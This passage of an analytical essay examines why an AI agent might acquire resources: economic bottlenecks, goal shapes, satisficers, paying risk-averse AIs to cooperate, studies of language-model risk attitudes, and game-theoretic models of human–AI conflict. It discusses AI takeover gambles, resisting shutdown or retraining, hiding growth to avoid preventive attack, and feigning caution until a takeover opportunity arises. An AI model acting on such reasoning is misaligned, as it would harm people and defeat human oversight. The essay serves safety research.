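The ceiling of twice the original output depends on how well K can replace L. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. For any elasticity σ below 1, making an input unlimited multiplies output by at most

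(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)),

where *s* is the share of all spending that went to that input at the start.

| Elasticity | Unlimited supply of inputs that were half of spending | Unlimited supply of inputs that were 2% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Output rises 19% | Output rises 0.5% |
| 0.5 | Output doubles | Output rises 2% |
| 0.8 | Output rises 16-fold | Output rises 8% |
| 0.9 | Output rises 512-fold | Output rises 20% |
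| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports two figures that fit this table. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would not transform the economy. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labor, or half of all inputs, would raise total output by 19%, the result in the first row. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same AI would double output, so the forecast depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well.

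Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, mention an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. They explain that this figure cannot settle whether labor will limit production, because it measures how well machines replace people when the division of tasks between them is fixed. When machines take over a task, people no longer limit how much of it gets done.

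### Weak links

One model divides production into many tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest one, the *weak link*, limits total output. Within each task, however, a machine can fully replace a person if it becomes cheap enough. An economy with unlimited machines for 99 of 100 tasks would still have limited output, but a machine that could do the last task would remove the limit.

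A firm automates a task when machines can do it for the same cost as people, so the switch brings no gain at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the United States, according to Jones and Tonetti's estimate. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvement in machines. This suggests that machines for additional tasks are worth far more than better machines for tasks already automated. However, the estimate rests on a weak measurement, because Jones and Tonetti relied on an AI research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in which years, a step they call "heroic".

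What an agent most needs changes as it acquires resources. An agent that has plenty of computing power but relies on people to repair its power lines gains little from another data center and much more from a robot that can repair the lines.

### Why the growth forecasts differ

Bottlenecks may restrain growth for as long as some tasks need people, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, according to Jones and Tonetti's summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Later forecasts differ mostly on how quickly AI will automate the remaining tasks.

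Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, one in which AI continues the past pattern of automation in American business and one in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. In both, automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, but growth explodes only when the last weak links, the tasks that limit output, are gone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add feedback between different kinds of research. Suppose a 10% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 7% and hardware progress by 4%, while a 10% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 7% and software progress by 4%. Software or hardware feedback alone would fade, because a 10% improvement speeds up further progress by only 7%. But if both improve by 10%, both speed up by about 11%, so growth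 accelerates. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds another feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change their result if automation advances fast enough.

| Forecast | What AI automates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, as reported by Conversable Economist | All cognitive labor | Total output 19% higher |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks at the past pace of US business | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
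| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks at the pace of the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other sectors | Infinite growth within six years |

The infinities mark where a model stops describing the real economy. If Ord is right about minimum generation times, growth will depart from these curves before then, though it could be very fast first. The other dates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and in an earlier version of their results, according to a summary from the Princeton webinar series Markus' Academy, explosive growth came only after 75 years.

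As evidence for slow growth, Jones notes that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, and that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. This is good evidence that a huge supply of one input does not transform an economy while people still do the other tasks, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can learn those tasks too, since no earlier technology could. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes roughly this objection. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and therefore predicts growth of at least 30%.

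*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any human task with enough computing power. As computing power grows in this model, machines eventually replace people in all bottleneck work, wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same job, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) summarizes and extends the model.

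Bara objects that physical work may take far more computing than mental work. In an illustrative example where computing power grows about 22% a year, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If machines could never do some essential physical task, labor would keep a share of income permanently. Whether that task would cap output or only slow its growth depends on the elasticity. Bara's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, so output would keep growing, about half as fast as computing power if the two kinds of work were equally important. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could no more than double until machines learned the physical work.

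### Computing power and research labor

The same question arises inside an AI company. Even if AI systems could do all the thinking that research requires, they would still need computers to test their ideas. The company could make rapid progress with the chips it has if thinking can replace experiments, but otherwise progress would soon depend on getting more chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labor and computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, a fixed supply of computers will allow fewer useful tests as the models grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct trial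 in which companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and computing, though they admit it would be expensive.

They also give an example in which better algorithms cannot replace hardware at all. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become, and if T is 20, it can never exceed 400. This limit is an extreme version of the finding that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for different ones.

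Using rough data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress can already accelerate without more people or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to accelerate without more people or computers, each additional point therefore has to make AI research about 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive.

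The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that an AI model made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. But this is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been increasing. Ord's mathematics also shows that weak feedback over one stretch of growth does not rule out much stronger feedback later.

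Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is more optimistic about the feedback. It gives a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, a 65% chance that better chip technology could, and an 80% chance that producing more chips could. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense because making more copies of an existing chip doesn't require new ideas, which become harder to find. It does require materials, factories and power, so the feedback loop most likely to keep accelerating is also the one that depends most on acquiring physical resources.

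### What is scarce now

Hardware purchases already account for much of the growth in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year better hardware multiplies computing power per dollar by 1.5, greater investment multiplies the amount of hardware by 2.5, and better algorithms multiply what that hardware can do by 3. Together, these multiply *effective computing power* by about 11 each year. If investment stopped growing but the other two trends continued, that figure would fall to 4.5.

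Investment can't keep multiplying by 2.5 each year for long. If it started at 1% of an economy growing 3% a year, it would exceed the whole economy in a little over five years. Cunningham and colleagues list capital, broader economic growth and electric power among the things that may soon limit computing.

Some projects fail for lack of local permission, which more steel and silicon would not secure. In the first three months of 2026, developers canceled at least 20 US data centers because of local opposition, and over three years they canceled projects worth $85 billion. A company in this position needs fewer chips, but has a motive to acquire land, electricity or political influence. It might offer the neighbors more, build its own power supply, look for a friendlier town, or lobby for different rules.

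How AI companies use their computing also shows how quickly bottlenecks can shift. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models and most of the rest for experiments. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of research computing it used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI labor became more useful, it began to compete with experiments for the same machines. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that share is, so it is hard to tell whether an additional chip is now worth more for AI labor or for experiments.

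### An economy's growth and one agent's share

Most growth forecasts describe everyone's combined holdings, so they are little help in predicting how much a single agent can acquire. If an agent owns 1% of an economy growing 2% a year, and its own holdings grow 20% a year, it will own half the economy after 24 years and all of it about four years later. The economy's 2% growth would limit this agent only once there was almost nothing left for it to buy or take.

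Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic feedback loop can also run through a single company. Better AI earns the company more revenue, which it spends on chips and data to produce better AI. This loop can accelerate even if it barely affects the wider economy, as long as the company is small enough that its purchases do not raise prices much. They report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. A forecast of slow economic growth over the next two decades is therefore compatible with one company or agent expanding rapidly.

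A bottleneck may even increase the reward for acquiring a larger share. In the formula with nine units of K and one of L, if competition pays each unit what it adds to output, the K earns 0.18 in total and the L earns 1.62. An agent that owns all the K would reduce its income to about 0.17 by adding a tenth unit, because every unit would then earn less. If it instead acquired the L, its income would rise to 1.8, ten times the original amount. Buying the L for 1.62 would gain it nothing, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper way, such as building a machine that does the work of L or taking control of L without paying for it.

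## How much the next unit is worth to the agent

Bottlenecks determine how much output another unit of a resource adds. Whether the agent has a reason to want that output depends on its goal.

A goal has *proportional value* if twice the resources are worth twice as much. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has such a goal if every ton of steel makes the same number. A goal has *diminishing value* if each unit of resources is worth less than the last. Total value may still grow without limit, for example as the square root or logarithm of resources. A goal is *satiable* if a limited quantity of resources can satisfy it fully or almost fully. Keeping one lighthouse lit for a year is such a goal.

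### Where each kind of goal stops

If an agent values resources in proportion to their quantity, a physical limit gives it no reason to stop before reaching that limit. For an agent that makes paperclips, the last galaxy it can reach would yield as many paperclips as an identical one nearby.

With other goals, the point at which the agent stops depends on the cost of a unit. In the table, R is the quantity of resources and *c* is the cost per unit, measured on the same scale as the agent's value. K is the amount of resources that brings the agent 63% of the way to full satisfaction, and 5K brings it 99.3% of the way.

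| Value of R units | Where the agent stops | Effect of a millionfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| R | Nowhere, if *c* is below 1 | None, if *c* was already below 1 |
| √R | 1/(4*c*²) | It wants a trillion times as much |
| ln R | 1/*c* | It wants a million times as much |
| 1 − exp(−R/K) | K ln(1/*c*K) | It wants about 14K more |
| Full at N units, with no value beyond | N | None |

Bostrom argues that falling costs could keep an expansion going despite steeply declining returns. That could work for an agent with logarithmic value. For an agent with the exponential formula, the millionfold fall in costs would raise the stopping point only from 7K to about 21K, so costs would have to keep falling exponentially just for the agent to grow at a steady pace.

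### Keeping 1% or gambling for everything

The shape of a goal also affects how much risk an agent will take. Suppose an agent can keep 1% of all resources for certain, or gamble on getting everything or nothing. If having nothing is worth zero, it should gamble when its chance of winning exceeds

U(1%)/U(100%).

If value is proportional to resources, that is 1%. If U = 1 − exp(−R/K) and K is 1% of the total, it is (1 − e⁻¹)/(1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 63%. The table's last column shows what happens if the agent discovers that the total is 1,000 times larger, while K and the amount it can keep for certain stay the same.

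| Value of R units | Chance needed to gamble | Chance needed if the total is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1% | 0.001% |
| Square root | 10% | 0.3% |
| ln(1 + R/K) | 15% | 6% |
| 1 − exp(−R/K) | 63% | 63% |
| Full at the amount it can keep | It never gains by gambling | It never gains by gambling |

If an agent values resources in proportion to their quantity, a ceiling on resources determines how much it can gain. The more it can gain, the worse the odds it will accept. This effect grows more slowly if each additional unit is worth less to the agent than the last, but it stops only if the total value the agent places on resources has an upper limit.

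An upper limit does little to make an agent cautious, however, if it is far above what the agent can get. With the same exponential formula and K equal to 10% of all resources, the agent gambles when its chance of success is above 9.5%. With K equal to the total, it gambles when the chance is above 1.6%, almost like an agent with proportional value. Whether a satiable goal makes an agent cautious depends on how the amount that satisfies it compares with the amount it can get safely. Tarsney's easy-to-please agents accept little risk because they can already get most of what they want.

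### Acquiring more in order to be certain

Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips suggests that giving an agent a fixed target doesn't solve the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he gives the general reason that a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. An agent with a target of a million paperclips could therefore keep building machinery to count them, an outcome he calls "infrastructure profusion". He allows for exceptions, such as a goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects on the world.

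A competing goal would also limit the counting, as it did for the agent that valued tulips too. But even an agent that cares only about its paperclips has to consider anything that endangers them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the batch is short, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Each check also has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the batch, perhaps because a robot mishandles it or someone objects to the new computers. The fourth check reduces the chance of a short batch by nine in a million, which outweighs that risk, but a fifth would reduce it by only 0.9 in a million, so the agent stops after four.

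Delay also makes certainty less valuable. If the first check needed material from a star and took 1,000 years, a discount rate of 1% a year would reduce its benefit from nine in a thousand to about 0.4 in a million. The check would then not be worth even a one-in-a-million risk today. Repeating a check also doesn't reduce every doubt. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, it will make the same mistake each time it counts.

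Keeping a goal met can take far more resources than meeting it once. Suppose the agent values every year in which its paperclips exist, and that D units of defenses reduce the yearly chance of losing them to 1%/D. The paperclips then last 100D years on average. If the agent doesn't discount future years, doubling the defenses doubles their value, so value grows in proportion to resources even though the agent wants only a limited number of paperclips.

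Now suppose the agent gathers all its defenses at the start, and that acquiring each unit has a probability *r* of provoking a disaster that destroys the paperclips. If ρ is the discount rate, the agent chooses D to maximize

(1 − r)ᴰ/(ρ + 0.01/D).

The table shows approximately how many units it acquires.

| Discount rate per year | Risk of 1 in 1,000 per unit | Risk of 1 in a million per unit | No risk |
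|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 1,000 | No stopping point |
| 0.01% | 270 | 9,950 | No stopping point |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | No stopping point |

Bostrom's argument holds exactly in the last column, where the agent gives up nothing to gain more certainty. If each unit carries any constant risk, the agent eventually stops acquiring, and it stops much sooner if it is impatient. With a discount rate of 1% and a one-in-a-million risk per unit, it stops with 99.8% of the most value it could have reached.

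But the risk may not stay constant. The benefit of another unit eventually falls as 1/D² for an agent that discounts and as 1/D for one that doesn't. If the risk falls faster than the benefit as the agent grows, the agent never stops acquiring. This could happen once the agent is too strong for anyone to fight. So the argument from certainty is stronger the less an agent has to fear.

A deadline in the goal gives an agent less reason to build lasting defenses. An agent that wants a million paperclips to exist at noon on Friday has no reason to protect them on Saturday, though it might still acquire a lot of resources before the deadline.

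### Stopping at "good enough"

Another proposal is to build an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that values paperclips in proportion to their number and is content with an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it stops making and counting them.

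Armstrong argues that an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target, if it can rewrite itself, is to become a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So unless other agents penalize maximizers, becoming one is at least as good by the satisficer's own measure, and it is easier than staying a satisficer if planning is hard and rewriting is simple. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless very careful programming rules this out.

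The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer would be acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer would choose this over other acceptable plans, such as making ten paperclips and stopping. Its choice depends on how it searches and breaks ties, and the definition specifies neither.

A reader's example in the comments on Armstrong's post shows that rewriting itself as a maximizer can sometimes be a satisficer's only acceptable plan. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. She knows she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, which would raise her expected total to nine, so she rewrites herself before the toss. Another reader replies that she wouldn't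 need to if she chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it, but she would then be acting like a maximizer anyway.

The agent's behavior also depends on whether the designer caps the expected number of paperclips or the value assigned to them. Armstrong's agent caps its *expected* number of paperclips, so it would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, an expected total of ten. An agent content with an expected 1% of all resources would find a 1% chance of taking everything as good as keeping 1% for certain. If the designer instead caps the paperclips' value at nine and has the agent maximize expected value, the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance becomes almost worthless. But this agent is a maximizer with a satiable goal, so Bostrom's argument about endless counting applies to it.

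Combining the two caps avoids both problems. An agent could count no more than nine paperclips toward its goal and be satisfied with an expected value of 8.9. It would reject the long shot and stop counting once it was about 99% sure. It might still reach its target by building a factory that never switched off, because its goal doesn't penalize extra paperclips. One reader regards such leftover machines as the main danger of satisficers. Breaking ties in favor of the plan that uses the fewest resources would help, if the agent also counted the resources used by anything it built.

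### Paying risk-averse AI systems

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have diminishing value for resources, whatever their final goals turn out to be. The aim is that a system with the wrong goal would accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a takeover. Their preferred formula is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

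where *w* is the system's wealth, including the present value of its future payments. It is the formula from the 1% gamble, with K equal to 1/α. In their main example α is 0.01 per dollar, so K is $100.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay it as promised. An offer of about $394, equivalent to about ten cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year, is enough to make it cooperate, however much a successful rebellion would bring. If the AI were 99% sure of payment, about $70 would be enough. With the same 51% trust, an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would have to be promised more than 98% of everything it could seize.

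Payment can't dissuade an AI from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 to the AI, a payment it expects with 51% probability is worth at most 0.51, while a rebellion with a 60% chance of success is worth almost 0.6. Forethought therefore expects payment to work on AIs that are powerful but whose rebellion could still fail. Humans could pay these AIs to reveal their goals or do safety research before stronger systems arrive.

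Stronger risk aversion isn't always safer. If K were $1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If K were $100, it would cooperate. There is more room to raise K than to lower it. With K at $1 million, the AI is nearly risk-neutral for gambles of around $1,000, but the payment that prevents a rebellion is still only about $3.94 million.

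Another advantage of this formula is that the AI accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million, because the wealth it already has multiplies the remaining value of every option by the same factor. Many other risk-averse agents take bigger risks as they get richer.

The risk-averse AI that Thornley and MacAskill propose would still want more money, and they hope to train it to work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth. An agent that values each additional unit less will stop acquiring more only if it also sees some downside to continuing, such as effort. Their proposal would therefore make the AI less willing to gamble without giving it a point at which it has enough.

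The formula also has an upper limit but no lower one. If the AI's final goal covers outcomes worse than having nothing, the loss grows exponentially as they get worse. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a small payment would help almost as much as taking over for safety, which such an AI might seem to have a strong reason to do. They calculate that 394 blue paperclips would offset about 98% of the harm from the 2,000 red ones. The payment helps only if the AI expects to receive and spend it even if the red paperclips are made.

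Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts from wants that an AI may already have and that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting a high score from a grader. The essay suggests giving the AI that score whenever developers don't catch it doing anything dangerous, much as a society tries to make sure that nobody has to steal to eat. To decide how much to give, developers would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of getting the outcome it wants most among those that are easy to provide.

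Redwood Research warns that meeting an agent's easily satisfied wants could leave an ambitious one in control of its behavior. Suppose 90% of an agent's value comes from the exponential formula, with K at 1% of all resources, and the other 10% is proportional to the resources it holds. If it already has 5% of everything, it won't gamble that for the rest unless its chance of winning exceeds about 90%. But it will always take more when doing so is safe, because each additional unit still adds to the proportional part.

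Some wants take few resources to satisfy today but have no end date. The essay counts motives about the distant future as hard to satisfy because developers have little control over what happens then. An AI that wants developers to keep its files forever has the same reason to acquire defenses as the agent that wants its paperclips to last.

### What is known about trained systems

Nobody has established which of these kinds of goals current AI systems have, or whether they have stable goals about resources at all. Most of the evidence comes from asking language models to choose between hypothetical gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) found in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that when prizes were astronomically large, the small model Qwen3-8B initially chose a safe, cooperative option only about 2% of the time, which is close to what proportional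 value would predict.

A model may also choose this way because it treats the question as a mathematics exercise and calculates the average payoff. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models choose more rationally than conversational ones and respond less to how a question presents the options. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to be a key reason. If so, a model's choices may show how it learned to solve such problems and little about what it would do with real money.

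Other training makes models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can look as careful as a person without deciding in a similar way. They tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite average payoff but which people will usually pay only a little to play.

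A model's preferences can also change with the wording of a question. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), most models split money equally with another party. Hiding the social context or directly adjusting the models' internal activity made them keep more for themselves. A single utility function may therefore describe a model poorly even if it fits one set of answers well.

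Training can change how models choose, at least in hypothetical cases. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles. In cases with astronomical stakes, their best methods raised the rate at which it chose the safe option from 2% to about 70%. They consider this too inconsistent for a reliable safeguard. An agent that gambled on a takeover at 30% of its opportunities would soon attempt one.

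Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a more general approach in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, including statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if they had been given the description. On questions in unfamiliar forms, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option about 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. One character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question where it should have been nearly indifferent.

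The training barely changed the models' stated interest in wealth, which is consistent with wanting more being different from being willing to gamble for it. It also made all four models favor immediate rewards more. If that carried over to real plans, it would act like a higher discount rate and make distant or slow acquisition less attractive. But nobody can safely test these models by giving them a real chance to take over, and an AI that already had an ambitious goal would have a reason to give cautious answers until it had such a chance.

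## Rivals, trade and the depletion of shared resources

An agent's goal determines how much it wants, but much of that may already belong to others. Other agents can resist, offer a trade, or use up a resource before the agent reaches it. Some writers conclude that a clever agent would rather trade than take, while others expect rivalry to push every agent to take as much as it can. The outcome depends largely on how evenly matched the agents are and whether anything can enforce their agreements.

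### Why an agent might prefer to trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite three arguments that powerful machines would not seize what people own. J. Storrs Hall (2007) expected them to behave ethically because they would gain from trade and from *comparative advantage*, leaving each task to whoever gives up least by doing it. Mark Waser (2008) called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", since cooperation, like resources, helps with many goals. Frank Tipler (2015) argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Tipler's argument is the weakest, because an agent can take nearby resources as well as distant ones, and abundance would do little to protect people if rivals were racing to claim those resources.

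Comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile even for an agent that does everything better than its partner. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could repair a server by piloting a robot, but this would take an hour of chip time, in which it could have found ten primes. A person will do the repair in exchange for a vaccine formula that takes the AI six minutes of chip time to work out. By hiring the person, the AI gives up one prime instead of ten, even if the robot is much better at repairs.

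The result depends on whether the AI is short of chips or energy. People do not need chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy is scarce, and the person uses 20 units during the repair while the robot and its chip use one, the AI does better to use the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. The shortage could also shift from chips to energy, since energy makes up more of the cost of computing as hardware gets cheaper.

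A more basic difficulty is that comparative advantage shows only that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, not that it is better than robbing them. The person who repairs the server may own land and a power supply that are worth more to the AI than all the repairs they could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore predict that an agent will trade only as long as trade yields more than force.

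### A game between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein use a two-player game with illustrative payoffs to examine when trade would yield more than attacking, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, so the owner may shut it down or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's would have a reason to prevent this.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
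|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

As in the earlier raiding example, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could then enforce small deals between humans and AIs, and the two sides could keep making them. If each side gains 3 from every deal, 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack.

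This calculation leaves out discounting. If an agent discounts by 0.06% or more from one deal to the next, even an endless series of deals is worth no more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein's claim that discounting would generally just mean more deals were necessary therefore holds only for agents with a lower discount rate. Most agents would be patient enough if there were one deal a day, since the threshold would then be about 20% a year, but hardly any would be with one deal a year. The calculation also leaves out what the winner of a war could earn by investing what it took. At a return of 0.06% per round, 5,000 earns 3 each round, as much as trade does, and the winner still has the 5,000.

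The calculation also omits the 3,000 that each side gets when nobody attacks. Including it would favor peace, because trade would then have to add only 2,000, which takes 667 deals.

Even when trade is worth more, each side has to trust the other to choose it. An agent that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If it is worth 6,000, 50% is enough, and at 9,000, 20% is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate. The series of deals must also have no known end. If both sides knew the date of the last deal, each would have a reason to attack shortly before it, and then a reason to attack earlier than the other.

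They also cite evidence about people, including a study that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trade. This evidence supports the idea that trade discourages violence between groups that need each other, but it is less relevant to an agent that could replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

### The range of peaceful divisions

Political scientists have a simple model of why two sides might divide something instead of fighting over it. Let the whole prize be worth 1. Side A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c₁ and B an amount c₂. On average, A gets p − c₁ from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c₂. If A receives a share x in a peaceful division, both sides do at least as well as by fighting when

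p − c₁ ≤ x ≤ p + c₂.

The width of this range is c₁ + c₂, the two sides' combined losses from war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side therefore expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40%.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses this reasoning to argue that an explanation of a war has to show what prevented the two sides from agreeing on a division. Because both sides lose something by fighting, there was a division that both would have preferred to war. A common mistake is to explain the war only by saying that both sides expected to gain more than they lost.

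A peaceful division still reflects each side's strength, which gives both a reason to arm. Suppose two agents divide a prize of 100 in proportion to the weapons they hold, and each weapon costs 1. If one agent has 25 weapons, the other does best by also buying 25. They split the prize equally without fighting, but together they have spent half its value on weapons. With ten agents, each buys nine weapons, and together they spend 90 of the 100. An agent with no rivals would need hardly any weapons.

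### Why the two sides may fail to agree

One obstacle is private information. Suppose that war costs each side 0.1, and that A is either weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance. B does not know which, but thinks there is a 20% chance that A is strong. A will accept 0.7 or more if it is strong, and 0.3 or more if it is weak. If B offers 0.7, there will be no war and B will keep 0.3. If B offers 0.3, it will keep 0.7 if A is weak and expect only 0.1 from war if A is strong, for an average of 0.58. B therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 20% risk of war.

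If A is strong, it cannot solve the problem by saying so, because a weak A would make the same claim. It could demonstrate a weapon, but this might help B prepare a defense. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because privacy would make it harder for humans to judge what an AI could do in a conflict.

A shift in power can prevent agreement even when both sides have complete information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers two sides that divide a steady flow of benefits. Suppose the flow is worth 1 a year, war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and an AI's chance of defeating humans will rise from 20% to 60% next year. By fighting now, humans can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year. By fighting next year, the AI could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year, so it will then refuse any deal that leaves humans with more than 0.52.

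If the AI promised to take only 0.3 a year forever, both sides would do better than by fighting now. But next year the AI would have every reason to demand more. Humans who foresee this and are patient enough will attack first. For very patient sides, Powell's condition for this kind of breakdown is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. A rise of up to 25 percentage points would have left room for a deal.

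The speed of an AI's growth also matters. If its chance of winning a war rose by four percentage points a year for ten years, it could avoid war by leaving humans nearly all of the flow of resources during that time. The threat of a preventive attack therefore gives a growing agent a reason to acquire resources slowly, but also a reason to hide how fast it is growing. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to improve themselves because a sudden jump in an AI's abilities could undermine every other agreement.

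Other promises fail for similar reasons. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, whichever strikes first wins it 70% of the time, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each then expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Both would gain by agreeing not to strike first, but neither can be sure that the other will comply.

Fearon also considers prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell replies that the two sides could draw lots with the same odds of winning as in a war. A would then expect p instead of p(1 − d), and B would gain too. The obstacle is again commitment, because the loser of the draw may fight anyway.

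Powell adds that keeping the peace can also consume a lot of resources. Suppose two equal sides each get 0.5 a year but use 0.15 of it for defense, leaving 0.35. If a war destroyed a fifth of the total flow, each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, or 0.4 a year on average, and the winner would no longer need to defend itself. If both sides are patient, they would therefore rather fight than continue the armed peace.

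### When one side can win cheaply

The most that B can keep in a peaceful division is

(1 − p) + c₁,

which is the chance that A would lose plus what the war would cost A. B's own losses in a war don't appear here. They only make B willing to accept less.

| A's chance of winning | Cost of the war to A | Most that B can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
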